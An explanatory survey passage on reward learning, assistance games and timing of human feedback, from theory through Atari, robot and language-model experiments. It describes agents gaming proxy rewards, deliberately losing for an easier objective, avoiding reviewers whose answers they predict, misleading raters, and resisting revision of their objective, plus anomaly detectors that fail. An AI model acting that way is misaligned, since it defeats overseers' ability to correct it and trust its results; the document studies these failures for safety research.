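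A reward model can provably learn value in place of reward in any environment with a finite number of states and actions, but the proofs that this leads to the worst result cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also concede that real proxies are unlikely to match their definition of conflation exactly. They cite a similar case from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching a key. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder whose proxy rewards patients for briefly resisting a compulsion. The AI might keep prompting brief abstentions and never build up to the longer ones that would cure the patient. The researchers expect a well-intentioned provider to notice and fix this, but the policy might then settle on another intermediate step that needed its own fix.

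## Theory: learning the objective while the system acts

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human decides what the proxy should contain, and the robot optimises whatever proxy it has. A system could instead treat people's wishes as unknown and learn about them while it works. If it plans around what it will learn later, it can start useful work before it knows the whole objective and ask only the questions that matter. But a system that can plan around future feedback may also gain by steering that feedback toward an objective that is easier to satisfy.

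### Learning first or learning throughout

An older plan separates learning the objective from acting on it. *Post-mortem-ing My Earliest ML Research Paper, 7 Years Later*, a retrospective on the website LessWrong, describes a naive version. Developers would infer a reward function representing human values from a large database of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise that function. The inferred function would be a fixed proxy, with the usual weaknesses of a proxy. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an alternative, which researchers call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment, and both try to maximise the human's reward function, which only the human knows.

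*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares the two designs formally. In both, a hidden parameter θ determines the true reward function, and the system starts with a probability P(θ) for each possible value. V(π, θ) is the average total reward of a policy π if θ is the true value.

Reward learning, the learn-first design, uses two modules. A learning module interacts with the human, perhaps by asking questions, and produces an updated probability b(θ) for each value. A control module then chooses the policy that maximises

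Σ b(θ) × V(π, θ), summed over all θ.

The control module cannot ask anything.

In assistance, a single policy both learns the objective and acts. The human's action at each step depends on the situation and on θ, so it is evidence about θ. The assistant's policy can depend on everything the assistant has seen, but not directly on θ. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a later paper on training such assistants, includes this restriction in its formal definition. The best policy maximises Σ P(θ) × V(π, θ), where V now includes the effects of the human's actions. The assistant has no separate instruction to learn, so it gathers evidence about θ only when knowing more would earn more reward later.

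Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL that reward learning and assistance coincide when an assistance game has two separate phases, with the human and the system only communicating in the first and the system acting without further information in the second. Reward learning is therefore a special case of assistance in which all learning must finish before any action begins. One-time feedback imposes the same restriction on a training run.

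### Baking a pie for someone who is out

Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The following figures are invented for illustration. Dinner is in three hours, and Alice gets home in two. Making the crust takes an hour, and filling and baking the pie takes another. The right pie on time is worth 1, and a wrong or late pie is worth 0.

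A reward learner has to choose a filling before it starts. It can guess now, with a one in three chance of being right, or wait for Alice and finish an hour after dinner, so its best expected score is 1/3. An assistant can make the crust first, ask Alice about the filling when she arrives, and finish on time with a score of 1. The reward learner's control module can't represent this plan, because the plan depends on an answer that isn't available at the start.

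The value of a question is the expected score of the best plan with the answer, minus the expected score of the best plan without it. Here the value is 1 − 1/3, or two-thirds of a pie, so the assistant should ask when interrupting Alice is less bad than losing that much pie. If she likes all three fillings equally, any pie scores 1, so the answer has no value and the assistant doesn't ask.

A reward learner can also choose its questions, but it chooses them by how much the answers would reveal about θ. Shah imagines a household robot that sensibly asks when Alice likes to eat, then what colour she would paint her house, then where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All three answers would reveal something about her reward function, but the learning module doesn't predict what the robot will be doing, so it has no basis for treating the last question as less relevant. An assistant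 can postpone that question until the answer is likely to matter.

The assistant can also learn without asking. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away. A reward learner would have to watch her bake a whole pie before it could help with the next one.

### Why alternating is not the same

Much interactive feedback differs from assistance, even though learning continues while the system improves. It alternates between reward learning and control, for example with ten steps of each. Shah and colleagues included this design because people often suggested it to them. Shah says it doesn't work, meaning that it doesn't secure the benefits of assistance. The two modules still don't communicate. The control module acts as if its current estimate were final, so the design gives it no incentive to make the crust first and leave the choice of filling open.

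Training with periodic feedback alternates in this way, so the pie example is weak evidence for interactive feedback during training. Alternation can still replace a bad proxy before it does much damage if the checks satisfy the speed-times-interval condition, but that benefit is different from the benefit of planning around future learning.

Shah distinguishes how a system is trained from how it reasons after training. His argument is mainly about how the system behaves once people are using it, and developers could use ordinary human feedback to train a policy that behaves like an assistant at that stage. His argument also concerns ideal agents. Solving an assistance game exactly means keeping a probability for every reward function Alice might have and updating all of them whenever she acts, which is computationally intractable for any large set of possibilities.

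### How an agent can gain by steering what it learns

Jan Leike, the lead author of the 2018 reward-modelling programme, was also one of four researchers who set out the main theoretical objection to learning an objective while acting on it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that acts and observes for a fixed number of steps, producing a history h. A learning process then assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R. The agent's score is the reward it earns under whichever function its own history has led to:

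V(π) = Σ P(h | π) × P(R | h) × R(h), summed over all h and R.

The policy π affects how well the agent does by a given standard, but it also affects which standard applies.

A learning process is riggable if the expected reward function depends on the agent's policy. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the probability of each reward function and the history is only evidence about those facts. Otherwise, it is influenceable.

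The running example is a child choosing between two careers. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 under the doctor function. The child asks one parent which function is right and takes the answer as final. Suppose the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". The process is then riggable, because the child can choose the objective by choosing whom to ask. The child asks the mother to get the larger reward.

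Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 under either function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available from asking the father. But this choice is worse under both functions, earning 9 instead of 10 under the banker function and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

If the child is sure that the parents agree but doesn't know on which career, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If each parent is instead equally likely to say banker or doctor, independently of the other, the child cannot rig the process but can still influence it. The expected reward function is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.

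Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. In an unriggable process, the agent's current estimate of the reward function equals the average of the estimates it expects to hold later, so no action shifts the estimate in a predictable direction. They also prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. If a process is riggable, its reward functions can always be relabelled so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

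An unriggable learning process can still lead to the wrong objective. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and rewards it for winning. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues also show that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. The agent would therefore also lose on purpose under the counterpart of the chess process. Designers need a process that the agent cannot influence and that also depends on the right facts.

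### Refusing to ask

The researchers trained agents on the career example in a grid of 12 squares. Money lies just north of the start, a stethoscope just south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The agent loses 0.1 reward each turn, and the researchers treat the mother's answer as correct. An agent that has asked neither parent treats the two reward functions as equally likely. The researchers compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one, whose objective is whatever it would have learned by going straight to the mother, whether or not it goes.

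| What the parents would answer | What the standard agent does | Score it optimises | True score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same, either career equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
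| Independent, each answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The most worrying case for interactive feedback is the one in which both parents would answer "doctor". The agent has learned which answer it would get, and it gets a higher score by its own measure if it never receives that answer. A system that plans around its feedback might therefore avoid reviewers as well as mislead them.

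The counterfactual agent has no such incentive. Armstrong and colleagues compare its objective to an instruction to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope an hour from now if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can put its own message in the envelope, but that won't change what they would have written. The method works for any learning process, but designers have to define the counterfactual in advance, including what counts as "asking" and "a parent". It also gives up part of the appeal of interactive feedback, because what people would have said about some default behaviour doesn't include their reaction to an exploit that only the actual agent discovered.

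Armstrong and colleagues write that if humans can modify a learning process while it runs, "it will almost certainly be riggable." Interactive feedback is such a process by definition. Their theorems identify the danger for a system that plans across updates, but don't provide a way to keep open-ended human correction while removing the system's incentive to steer it.

### Later work on assistance

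A commenter on the Alignment Forum essay *learning and manipulating learning* agreed that learning with a human in the loop has these pitfalls and welcomed the attempt to define safety properties mathematically. In theory, assistance games avoid these pitfalls. *AssistanceZero* argues that they remove incentives for deception because the assistant's score depends on the hidden θ and not on what the human reports. If θ is fixed and the assistant correctly models how people behave, its learning process is uninfluenceable.

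The second condition is hard to meet. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot should infer from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done with a different goal. Suppose Alice reaches for the apples 90 percent of the time if she wants apple pie and 10 percent of the time if she wants a different pie. Seeing her take apples should raise the robot's estimate that she wants apple pie from 33 to 82 percent. But if the robot has hidden the other fruit, she takes apples whichever pie she wants, and the estimate should stay at 33 percent. A robot whose inference ignored the hiding would still raise its estimate to 82 percent. If its planner predicted this and apple pies were the easiest to make, the robot would expect to gain by hiding fruit, so the flaw in its model of the human would make the process riggable again.

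Computation is the other obstacle. According to *AssistanceZero*, most earlier experiments used about ten possible reward parameters in small grid worlds, while its own environment has about 10^400. At that size, any practical method has to approximate the ideal assistant, and a proof about the ideal may not hold for the approximation.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each of T rounds, the human sees a hidden state of the world and the assistant sees only the human's action. The algorithms guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the total reward that the best pair of policies chosen in hindsight would earn, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T to the power of 3/4. The shortfall per round shrinks slowly, and halving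 it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. The guarantee applies when the human also follows a learning algorithm, which few reviewers would do.

### Whether ordinary training plans across the update

Steering an update can benefit a system only if its score includes rewards that arrive after the update. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the score always includes these rewards because the agent learns its reward function within the same history that it optimises.

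Suppose instead that the child's question and the child's career are in separate training episodes, with an update to the reward between them. In the first episode, asking the mother gives a reward of −1 and asking the father gives 0. In the second, the reward is 10 after the mother's answer and 1 after the father's. Training that scores each episode separately makes asking the father more likely, because 0 is better than −1 and the later reward doesn't count toward the choice of whom to ask. If the score covers both episodes and counts the second at a fraction γ of its value, asking the mother scores higher when −1 + 10γ > γ, or when γ is greater than 1/9.

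Ordinary training with periodic feedback scores episodes separately. The reward model stays fixed while the algorithm computes an update, each episode ends before reviewers change anything, and later versions of the reward model don't alter the credit that earlier behaviour received. This kind of training doesn't meet the requirement, so the objection doesn't apply to it directly.

It could apply indirectly in several ways. A system that keeps working while people revise its objective may be scored over a period that includes the revision. If it evaluates future outcomes by its current objective rather than the revised one, it gains by preventing the revision. Designers who run many training runs and keep the one with the highest final learned reward also select across updates, and may favour a run whose reward model drifted toward rewarding something easy. Even if the algorithm never rewarded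 a policy for steering an update, the policy could still learn to reason about its own training and act on a goal it had picked up some other way.

A system can mislead a reviewer within a single episode without any of this, because behaviour that wins mistaken approval scores well immediately, as experiments with human raters have found. One-time feedback has the same weakness, so the problem comes from using approval as the proxy, not from updating the proxy during the run.

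The theorems describe ideal planners and give no rates, so experiments are needed to measure how often trained systems try to steer their feedback. Experiments are also needed to test whether the alternating design that developers use works. Under assistance theory, this design has none of the benefits of planning ahead, and the steering results mostly do not apply to it. Neither assistance theory nor the steering results predict whether reviewers who revise a reward model every few thousand updates will get a better policy than reviewers who judge once at the start.

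## Experiments in games and simulated robots

Games and robot simulators let researchers test directly whether the timing of feedback matters. Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained agents on people's judgements of short video clips and compared feedback given throughout training with feedback given only at the start. Their study and the follow-ups up to 2023 used small networks and simple tasks and are now dated, but researchers still use much of the method. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm some of the early findings and qualify others.

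### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward model together, with three processes running at once:

1. The policy acted in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. Software picked pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chose the better clip, called a tie, or answered "can't tell", in which case the software discarded the pair.
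3. The reward model learned to fit the answers collected so far.

The processes ran asynchronously, so the policy kept training on the latest version of the reward model while people compared clips of its behavior.

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. If R_A and R_B are the totals for clips A and B, the method assumes that a person prefers A with probability

e^(R_A) ÷ (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)).

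If the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B, the formula predicts that a person will choose A 73 percent of the time. The reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Training reduces the sum of these penalties, so an unexpected choice of B lowers A's rewards and raises B's. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

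People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. To allow for this, the researchers assumed that 10 percent of answers were random. That lowers the prediction in the example from 73 to 71 percent and caps every prediction at 95 percent, so one mistake on an easy pair can't distort the model much.

### Which clips to show, and when

The researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged their outputs to get the reward. To choose questions, the software drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those for which the models' predictions differed most. If the models gave clip A a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of being preferred, the answer would help show which prediction was right. If all three gave 50 percent, the software would probably skip the pair, since every model already rated the clips about equally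 good.

Christiano and colleagues called this a crude measure of uncertainty, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found it no better than random choice and dropped it. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tracked where the chosen clips came from and offers one explanation. The models often disagreed most about situations the current policy was unlikely to encounter, so the answers did little to correct what the policy was doing. Choosing clips from situations it had recently visited worked considerably better. Even frequent feedback can therefore come too late if reviewers are judging old behaviour.

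People made comparisons throughout training, but more often early on. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy. The rate of comparisons then fell in proportion to 2 million ÷ (T + 2 million), where T is the number of frames of training so far, so it halved after 2 million frames. Early comparisons keep the policy from learning bad behavior from an untrained reward model, and later ones cover situations that only a more competent policy reaches. On Atari, the reward model also learned from only the most recent 3,000 comparisons, so that old ones wouldn't outweigh new ones.

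Ibarz and colleagues used a similar schedule but collected feedback periodically rather than continuously. They kept the reward model fixed for 100,000 steps at a time. When people did the labelling, they did it about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps, throughout the run. A full run had 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 more spread over 50 million steps. By the formula for their schedule, the first session needed about 565 comparisons and the last about 60, which would take about 45 minutes and five minutes at the 750 comparisons an hour that the researchers allowed for.

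### Results and costs

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks with a known score, which they hid from the agent, and on behaviours that had no score.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Strong in some games, weak in others |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
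| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Moved forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time |

Each comparison took three to five seconds, so the scored tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People judged less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. The backflip needed less than an hour. It is probably the clearest example of a behaviour that people can recognise but would struggle to write a reward for. However, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and could assess the result only by watching it.

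The researchers also ran the scored tasks with synthetic answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these answers, agents on the robot tasks did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes just before success, which gives the policy earlier hints. Marklund and colleagues showed that confusing means with ends in this way could ruin a policy, but here it apparently helped.

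On Atari, training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40 percent fewer synthetic answers. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Uneven timing may have contributed to the overall gap between human and synthetic answers, since contractors worked in bursts and their answers could be concentrated in a narrow range of situations. On one robot task, Hopper, progress was irregular after a contractor departed from the usual schedule. But the researchers ran each task only once with human feedback, so this result can't establish that timing was the cause.

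A day of computing for an Atari run cost about $25, while 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because computing already cost nearly as much as the labels, the researchers concluded that reducing the number of comparisons would have diminishing returns. The labeling estimate assumes non-experts watching very short clips, and the cost would be quite different for work that only a specialist can judge.

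### Asking every question at the start

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with all the comparisons collected at the beginning of training. They kept the rest of the method the same and used about as many comparisons as in the standard version. Agents trained with this one-time feedback did poorly. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, for example, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

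This happened because the situations that the policy visited changed. An untrained Pong player moves its paddle more or less at random and misses nearly every ball. Suppose the true reward is −1 for losing a point, +1 for winning one and 0 otherwise. Early clips show many lost points and almost no wins, so the reward model learns that missing the ball is bad but gets few examples showing that getting it past the opponent is good. It might assign −1 to a lost point and about 0 to everything else. Under that reward, an endless rally scores about as well as winning the point and is safer than trying to win it.

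As the policy improves, it starts playing long rallies that nobody has judged. If people are still comparing clips, they will see the first few points it wins by luck alongside ordinary rallies, and the reward model will learn from their answers that winning is better. With one-time feedback, nobody makes that comparison, and training moves the policy outside the range of behaviour the reward model was trained on, where it was reasonably accurate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition describes the same problem for a hand-written proxy, which is a reliable guide only while the state stays close to the one the human last looked at.

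A program answered all the questions in this comparison, without the errors people make when they tire or misread a clip. It was equally accurate in both versions, so the difference in results comes from when the questions were asked and which behaviour they covered. The comparison doesn't show whether people would have recognised the fault or judged it consistently. It also tests only an extreme form of one-time feedback, in which the judged behaviour came from a policy that could barely play.

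### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also tested a fixed reward under conditions that should have suited it much better. They took the reward model from their most successful run of each game, after it had learned from all 6,800 synthetic comparisons, and trained a new agent on it without further feedback. The model's training data included skilled play as well as beginners' play. If the only problem with a fixed reward were that its training data lacked behaviour from late in training, freezing the model at this stage should have been safe.

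The new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with continuing feedback in any of the nine games, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the game score fell sharply while the predicted reward kept rising. The reward models were accurate over long stretches of play, but one weakness was that they were less precise about exactly when a reward was due. In some games, an agent can exploit that imprecision to collect predicted reward without finishing the task that would have earned it.

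The frozen reward model had been accurate enough for the agent that trained alongside it, but a new agent explores differently and can find loopholes that the first one never tried. With continuing feedback, reviewers can mark down an exploit once the agent uses it regularly. In runs with continuing feedback, Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score drop temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when some answers were wrong, but they found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. This is the most direct support in these experiments for the claim that interactive feedback corrects reward errors before they become permanent, though the sample was small, with nine games and only a few runs of each.

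Neither study varied the checking interval. Ibarz and colleagues cut the number of comparisons to a half, a quarter and a sixth, but the program still answered after every 100,000 steps. The experiments show that continuing feedback can work better than stopping it, but not how long the gap between checks could become before the benefit disappeared.

### Replacing the program with people

In some of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues used feedback from contractors who had no experience of reinforcement learning. The agents in these experiments also started by learning from recordings of an expert player. In most games, agents trained with human feedback did about as well as those trained with synthetic feedback. They did better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

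The contractors gave the wrong answer by mistake in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons. This hardly mattered in most games but substantially hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Other problems arose because the contractors tried to be helpful. The instructions told them to judge only the events in the clip, but in Pong and Breakout they gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring. The reward model learned this preference so well that the agent could sometimes earn more predicted reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge the contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

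These reviewers watched the current policy throughout training, so continuing feedback evidently doesn't prevent people from teaching the wrong objective. More of the same answers would have strengthened the preference for hitting the ball. The contractors could also have had a reasonable objective that differed from the game's score. Thinking that dying is bad is not necessarily a mistake, and it counts as one in the experiment only because the researchers chose the score as the true objective.

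### Sudden losses of true reward

Continuing feedback works best if faults develop slowly enough for a reviewer to catch them, but with four of the nine flawed proxies that Pan and colleagues tested, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly once its network passed a certain size, and the true reward dropped sharply. The cars that stopped on the highway ramp were one case. Another was a simulated epidemic in which the proxy included health and economic costs but not political ones. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions before there were visible signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but a real government might have faced public unrest.

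The type of flaw seemed to matter. Four of the proxies included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these lowered the true reward as networks grew. Another four measured success differently from the true objective, for example by using average speed in place of commuting time, and three of these lowered the true reward. The only proxy that monitored just part of the road network also lowered it. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, and one Riverraid proxy that did no harm with larger networks did harm with longer training. Some agents in the same game also found a simulator bug that nobody had planted, which kept the plane at the start of the level while the clock ran.

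Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the proxy and the true reward less than 1 percent of the way through training and again at the point of highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower at the second point but usually still high, even when the policy was hacking the reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the same traffic task to explain how this can happen. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed looks like a good proxy. Optimisation then finds unusual behaviour for which the relationship no longer holds. A designer who checks the proxy against the starting policy's behaviour will therefore approve the proxy.

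Automatic monitoring could not reliably replace human inspection. Pan and colleagues built detectors that compare a policy with a trusted one. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50 percent. One detector scored 89 percent on a traffic task but 45 percent on the epidemic task. Another scored 88 percent on the epidemic task but 57 percent on a different traffic task. Each detector fell below 60 percent on at least one task, so designers would have to know roughly what fault to expect to choose one.

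Most of these results come from comparing networks of different sizes, so behaviour may not change as abruptly within a single run. If it does change that abruptly, reviewers can't safely decide how often to check a policy based on how fast it has recently been changing. For coding tasks, *SimHack* instead uses a few reference runs to forecast when hacking will begin, which could help reviewers decide when to check.

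### Correcting a wrong reward during training

In the experiments on learned rewards, the agent began with no reward. More often, designers have a hand-written reward that is mostly right and want feedback to override the part that is wrong. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) tested a method for this called ITERS. The agent trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps and then pauses. The user sees its ten best episodes according to the current reward, marks any stretch of bad behaviour and explains what was wrong with it, for example by pointing to repeated turns. Software generates 10,000 variations of the marked stretch that keep the feature the user pointed to and randomise the rest. A second model learns from these to recognise the behaviour, its output becomes a penalty in the reward, and the same agent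 resumes training.

Showing the user the highest-scoring episodes is sensible because reward hacking should appear there. The simplest task was a small grid in which the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal, lost 1 for each step forward and lost nothing for turning. If the goal was three steps away, walking there earned −2 and spinning on the spot earned 0, so the agent spun. The other two tasks were driving on a highway with no penalty for changing lanes, and managing a shop's stock with no charge for deliveries.

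ITERS corrected all three faults. On average, the grid task needed 3 marked stretches of behaviour over 50 rounds of training, the shop needed 4.34 over 30 rounds, and the highway needed 123.33 over 50 rounds. The highway needed more because an agent can change lanes too often in many different circumstances, and each correction covered only some of them.

These numbers probably understate the work involved, because the "user" was a program with an exact rule for what to mark, such as more than two lane changes in five steps. Gajcin and colleagues left a study with real people for later. The result also depended on the strength of the penalty. On the highway, only the strongest of three penalties brought lane changes down to the intended level within 50 rounds, but on the grid the strongest of four was not the fastest, perhaps because it also punished good behaviour. The researchers could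 tell which penalty worked by comparing each agent with one trained on the true reward, a comparison that a designer with only a faulty reward couldn't make.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reused four tasks from the reward-hacking literature, including Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations. The method keeps the hand-written proxy reward and learns a correction to add to it. After each round of policy training, it collects comparisons between the new policy's behaviour and that of a reference policy, which need not be very good. In one task, an agent has to water tomatoes but can instead stand at a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. When the comparisons favour a reference policy that actually waters a few tomatoes, the method lowers the reward for standing at the sprinkler and is designed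 to leave the rest of the proxy reward unchanged.

Correcting an existing reward needed far fewer comparisons than learning one from nothing. After two corrections, the method was well ahead of every rival in three of the tasks, and in traffic control it tied with a version of the 2017 method. The comparisons came from a program that made occasional random errors. The experiment supports the general idea of correcting a reward in response to what the policy does, but it also shows that continuing feedback does not guarantee steady improvement. In several tasks, the older rival methods got worse or fluctuated as they received more feedback, because a small change in the learned reward could cause a large change in the policy.

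*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) adds another qualification with a new test of frozen reward models, which were trained on early data and then held fixed while the policy kept learning. The frozen model was good enough where the early data captured the true reward. In the Absent Supervisor environment, the early data did not capture it, and the policy hacked the reward and collapsed. This fits the mixed results on Atari, where freezing caused a collapse in some games but not others. The reward model in this test learned from the observed reward, including its flaws, rather than from people, so continuing to update it without another safeguard would have taught it to reward the exploit. Updating a reward model during training helps only if the new data contain information about the true objective.

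*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) still uses parts of the 2017 design. It collects feedback most often at the start, then less often, and averages several reward models. After each update it also rescores the agent's stored experience, so corrections apply to old behaviour as well as new. In online tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the method in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) scored 665 on average, against 284 for a standard baseline. Both methods received feedback during training, so the difference reflects how well they used it.

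*PrefMoE* (2026) uses no live interaction and tests ways to learn a reward from fixed sets of crowdsourced comparisons on robot benchmarks. This is cheaper and easier to repeat, but it can't show what further questions would have added. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) combines the two approaches. People score the agent in real time, and because their standards drift, the method compares only scores given close together. A reward model takes over when they leave. From then on the agent trains without correction, as it did in the three Atari games where the frozen model failed.

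### What the simulators made easy

Knowing the true reward made these experiments possible, but it also removed some of the difficulty. The researchers used it to generate flawless answers, to choose the best reward model to freeze, and to check whether a correction had worked. Without it, designers have no easy way to tell which version of a policy to keep when the policy improves and deteriorates from one update to the next. According to the repair study, this instability would make competing methods impractical in tasks where the true reward is unknown.

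The tasks also suited short clips. Two seconds of video are enough to see whether a robot is upright or a ball has gone past a paddle. Even on Atari, though, some objectives didn't fit. In Seaquest, a submarine has to collect divers and bring them to the surface before its air runs out. The agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues never learned to surface, partly because the comparisons didn't show how much more a full load of divers was worth than shooting another enemy. Someone choosing between rewards of 10 and 11 gives the same answer as someone choosing between 10 and 100. Faults that take hours or days to show their effects would be even harder to judge from short clips.

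Mistakes did no real harm in any of these experiments. With continuing feedback, the score collapsed for a while before reviewers' answers brought it back. Ibarz and colleagues could treat this as a successful correction because only game points were lost. The same temporary collapse in a system giving insulin to a real patient could have killed the patient before the next check.

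## Experiments with language models

Language-model developers adopted the 2017 method with few changes. People compare two written answers instead of two video clips, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The Pong agents with one-time feedback ended up in endless rallies, and researchers have measured an equivalent failure in language models precisely enough to fit an equation to it. In nearly all of these experiments, a large model judges the answers instead of a person. This makes it practical to collect hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but it leaves out most kinds of error a human reviewer can make.

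### Training against a reward model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible next token. Developers usually start from a model that has learned to predict a large body of text and then to imitate good answers written by people. This starting policy writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a reviewer picks the better one. The reward model is usually another language model, altered to output a single number for a whole answer. It learns from the reviewer's choices using the same formula as in the robot and Atari experiments.

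Developers often reduce the reward by a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual objective as

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting policy,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward ÷ λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the starting policy gives a short answer 90 percent of the time and a long one 10 percent, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. If λ is 1, the best policy gives the long answer 45 percent of the time. If λ is 0.5, it does so 86 percent of the time. A strong penalty limits how much the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes, but also how much it can learn from the reward model's correct judgements.

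The reward model is least reliable on the kind of text that training produces. It was trained on answers from the starting policy, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that these mostly deserve low rewards, so the model has few examples for calibrating high scores. Training then pushes the policy toward answers with high scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of answer length. If the longer answer was always better in the comparisons reviewers made, the reward model may learn to favor longer answers without limit. The policy then writes long answers even when people would prefer short ones, a problem the researchers had seen in other experiments.

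### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much training has changed a policy. For each answer y, take the probability that the new policy π gives it, divide by the probability under the starting policy π₀, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this number over the answers that the new policy writes:

KL = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y)), summed over all answers y.

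The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. In the example above, moving the long answer from 10 to 45 percent gives a divergence of about 0.41 nats. At 10 nats, the new policy's answers are typically e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as they were under the starting policy. The divergence adds up over tokens, so a 500-token answer reaches 10 nats with an average change of only 0.02 nats per token.

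Best-of-n is a simpler way than reinforcement learning to move a policy toward high scores. It leaves the model unchanged, has it write n answers, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The standard formula for its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition requires people to check the system before it moves beyond a safe distance, and KL divergence is a practical candidate for measuring that distance. But Gao and colleagues caution against comparing KL divergence across training methods. A policy can change a great deal without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour considerably. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

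### The overoptimisation law

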